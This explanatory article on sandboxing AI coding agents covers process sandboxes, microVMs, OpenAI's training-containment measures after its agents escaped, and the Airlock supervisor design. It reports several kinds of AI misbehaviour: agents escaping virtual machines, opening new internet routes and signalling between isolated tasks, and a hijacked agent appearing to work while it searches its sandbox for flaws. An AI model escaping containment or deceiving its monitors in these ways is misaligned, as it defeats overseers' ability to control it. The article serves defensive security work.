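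WSL2, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs a Linux kernel in a small virtual machine. The virtual machine adds a second boundary around the Linux sandbox, but it does little to protect a developer's documents because WSL2 normally makes the Windows drives available inside it. Nono, an open-source sandbox that uses Landlock, needs WSL2 to run on Windows. Its developers told Help Net Security that they were still researching how to enforce its limits on Windows directly.

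### Comparisons of separate products

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski Security, compares four of the products available to developers who want more than the built-in sandbox. Nono restricts processes on the host's kernel, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox give the agent a microVM, and OpenShell can place the agent's environment in a container.

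A developer shouldn't rank these products by boundary strength alone. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) points out that OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Codex's built-in sandbox work at "fundamentally different layers". Docker Sandboxes would protect the laptop better than nono if the new package exploited a kernel flaw, but its microVM alone wouldn't help if the agent misused a token. Nono has a newer feature for that problem, which gives each tool call its own narrow permissions instead of the agent's full permissions.

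In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting tested four sandboxes with six types of attack. *AI Insight #5* reports that none blocked everything, but each was better than no sandbox. The four were Claude Code's own sandbox, nono and two that TNG had built, one of them a Docker container. The test project was a made-up app whose `.env` file was full of API keys. TNG had no motive to report that its own sandboxes failed, so the result is believable, though six types of attack are too few to rank the sandboxes. A stronger boundary isn't always the remedy. When a secret is stored in the project, as in this test, it is inside the sandbox with the agent, and a microVM around both doesn't separate them.

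### How more capable models change the choice

Restricted processes and containers were a reasonable choice when it took a skilled specialist weeks to find a new kernel flaw. An attacker who had one would save it for a valuable target rather than use it on a billing library. Models are making such flaws much easier to find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

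In the billing job, a hijacked agent with such a model could study its own sandbox and search for a flaw while appearing to work on the test. The author of a malicious package could also use a model to find a flaw beforehand and include the exploit in the package, where it could work even if the billing agent's own model behaves well.

Adding restrictions helps less than it seems to if they all depend on the same software. As an invented example, suppose a package has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a working exploit for the host's kernel. Combining Landlock, seccomp and a container leaves that chance about the same if the kernel flaw defeats all three. A microVM adds a separate guest kernel, which the package would have to defeat before escaping the microVM. If the chances of containing those two exploits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and are independent, the chance of containing both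 is 1 in 10 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because one capable model could find both exploits.

Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping from virtual machines as well as containers by exploiting misconfigurations and bugs. Developers therefore have to install kernel and sandbox updates quickly, since a capable model can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. They also need a way to detect an escape and stop the agent after the boundary has failed.

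### Containment during training

Agents have repeatedly escaped from sandboxes during training. In August 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for code written by models. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also changed its network so that taking over one job would not by itself open a route to the internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these changes were not enough.

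The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says it covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. The monitoring system had raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI said it would retrain the model from scratch instead of resuming the run.

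OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the measures that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models produce in research. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

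OpenAI gives several reasons for being stricter here than with released models. A model in training may not have finished its safety training, and many of its actions happen without individual review. Research can also involve far more agents than ordinary use, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

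OpenAI continually tests the isolation by having groups of its strongest models try to break through it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The findings confirm that a virtual machine is not enough to contain models of this kind. A test can reveal only the weaknesses that the testing models can find, so OpenAI has to repeat it whenever it trains a stronger model.

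The system for stopping jobs is separate from the isolation boundary. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that the servers cause this delay by briefly storing their permission to continue, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

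The 35 seconds begin when someone, or the monitor, decides to stop the job. With September's detection and response times, the agent would have had about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. A fast halt can limit a long campaign, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so isolation and narrow permissions have to prevent quick, irreversible actions. Stopping a model's output also doesn't end programs the model has already started, so the sandbox has to kill those itself.

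### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

Even with a microVM, software on the host normally enforces the policy. If the agent escapes and takes over the host, it can change the policy and erase the log. In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented Airlock, an adaptation of NVIDIA's OpenShell, which is meant to keep the policy and the log out of the agent's reach even if it controls the host.

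Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. The agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker run in the workload machine. The supervisor, the policies, the real credentials and the log are in the Airlock machine. The processor and its firmware protect each machine from the other and from the host.

The workload machine has only two simulated devices, one for files and one for connections, instead of its own disk and network card. The Airlock machine operates both devices. The two machines communicate through memory that only they can access, and the firmware prevents the workload machine from sharing memory with the host.

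For example, when `pytest` opens the invoice test, the workload machine's kernel sends the request to the file device. The Airlock machine checks the path against the file policy, opens the file on its own disk and returns the contents. Connection requests go to the supervisor as in ordinary OpenShell, but through the other device.

If the new package exploits a kernel flaw and takes control of the workload machine, it can remove the Landlock rules there and replace the broker. But it still has to send every file request to the Airlock machine, which checks the request as before, and it has no other route to the network. It also can't read the real credentials, because the agent only ever had placeholders.

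#### A log that survives a takeover

The Airlock machine records each policy, file decision and connection. To save time, it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one entry. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so nobody can remove one from the middle without being detected. The machine sends the entries in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new records but never changes or deletes old ones.

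If an agent took over the Airlock machine as well, Airlock could no longer enforce anything, and later ledger entries would be worthless. Earlier entries would survive, but the ledger could be missing a few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests whose records the machine hadn't yet sent. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms its entry, because nobody can undo a connection once it has carried data out.

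An outsider can also use a signed statement from the hardware to check which software and policies the Airlock machine started with. For example, the company's package server could allow downloads only by agents confined by a known policy. The statement doesn't prove that the agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the software since it started.

#### What Airlock trusts and what it leaves out

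Airlock doesn't trust the agent, the broker, the workload machine's kernel, the host's operating system or the software that runs the virtual machines. It trusts the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including that machine's Linux kernel. By Anderson's standard, this is far too much code to verify, but the agent can reach only the small part that handles requests from the two devices. The components that Abdollahi and colleagues added or changed total about 12,600 lines.

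Airlock doesn't cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, or denial of service. Some hidden channels remain, so an agent cooperating with a compromised host could still signal to it, for instance through the timing of its actions. Airlock needs another system to protect stored files from someone who restores an older version of the disk. It also doesn't cover the misuse of services that the policy permits, such as a deletion request sent with a valid token.

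#### Performance

No processor with the necessary Arm technology was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock, so they used an emulator to confirm that the design worked. They then measured its speed on a small Radxa development board, with software standing in for the missing hardware, and compared it with ordinary OpenShell inside one confidential virtual machine. Both set-ups had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory in total, but with Airlock the agent's own virtual machine received only two of the processors and 2 GB.

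| Test | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s, or 95.0 s with the external log |
| Time spent on local work in each task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35 µs | 31 µs |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 172 µs | 375 µs |
| Data transferred per second between agent and supervisor | Baseline | 51 to 70% lower |
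| Small writes directly to disk, per second | Baseline | 13% lower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues, per second | Baseline | 35% lower |

The task times are averages from 12 tasks, each run six times with GPT-6.1 Sol. Local work took a third longer, but whole tasks took only 7 percent longer because most of their time was spent waiting for the model. The external log added another 4 percent because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

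The 7 percent figure is rough because differences between runs were about as large as the effect. Disk-heavy tasks, for example, finished 4 percent sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. They expect real hardware to be faster than their board. The evidence for the design's security is an analysis of its parts, and the next test should give a capable model control of the workload machine and let it try to get out.

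### Laptop, shared service and frontier training

On a personal laptop, an up-to-date process sandbox is enough for agents that edit familiar code, if the developer reviews the result. The billing job runs a stranger's package, so a microVM is worth using there. Docker Sandboxes provides one for Claude Code, Codex and other agents, and Willison starts the simplest of his external sandboxes with only two commands. The developer should give the microVM a copy of the project and no credentials, and still apply the file and network rules inside it. If the laptop can't run a microVM, the built-in sandbox is still far better than an ordinary shell.

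A shared service runs code from many customers, so an escape could expose all of them. The service should run each job in its own microVM and delete the microVM afterwards. Docker sells this as a hosted service, and InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that it uses the same commands as the laptop version. Because each microVM has its own kernel, a bug like the one that crashed DeepSeek's machine would normally end only one customer's job. gVisor is a sensible second choice where hardware virtualisation is unavailable, and Pillar Security reports that the cloud company Modal runs more than 20,000 containers with it. Ordinary containers are suitable only when all the code comes from people who trust each other.

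In frontier training, the developer should assume that the model will eventually get through any single boundary. Each job should run in a microVM inside a network with no route to the internet. The policies, credentials and logs should be kept on separate physical machines until processors that can run Airlock are available. Airlock would then protect the supervisor from a compromised host, but an agent that had escaped onto that host could still attack other machines it could reach. The network boundary therefore has to hold even when the host is compromised, and the developer should test it with the strongest available model before each new training run.
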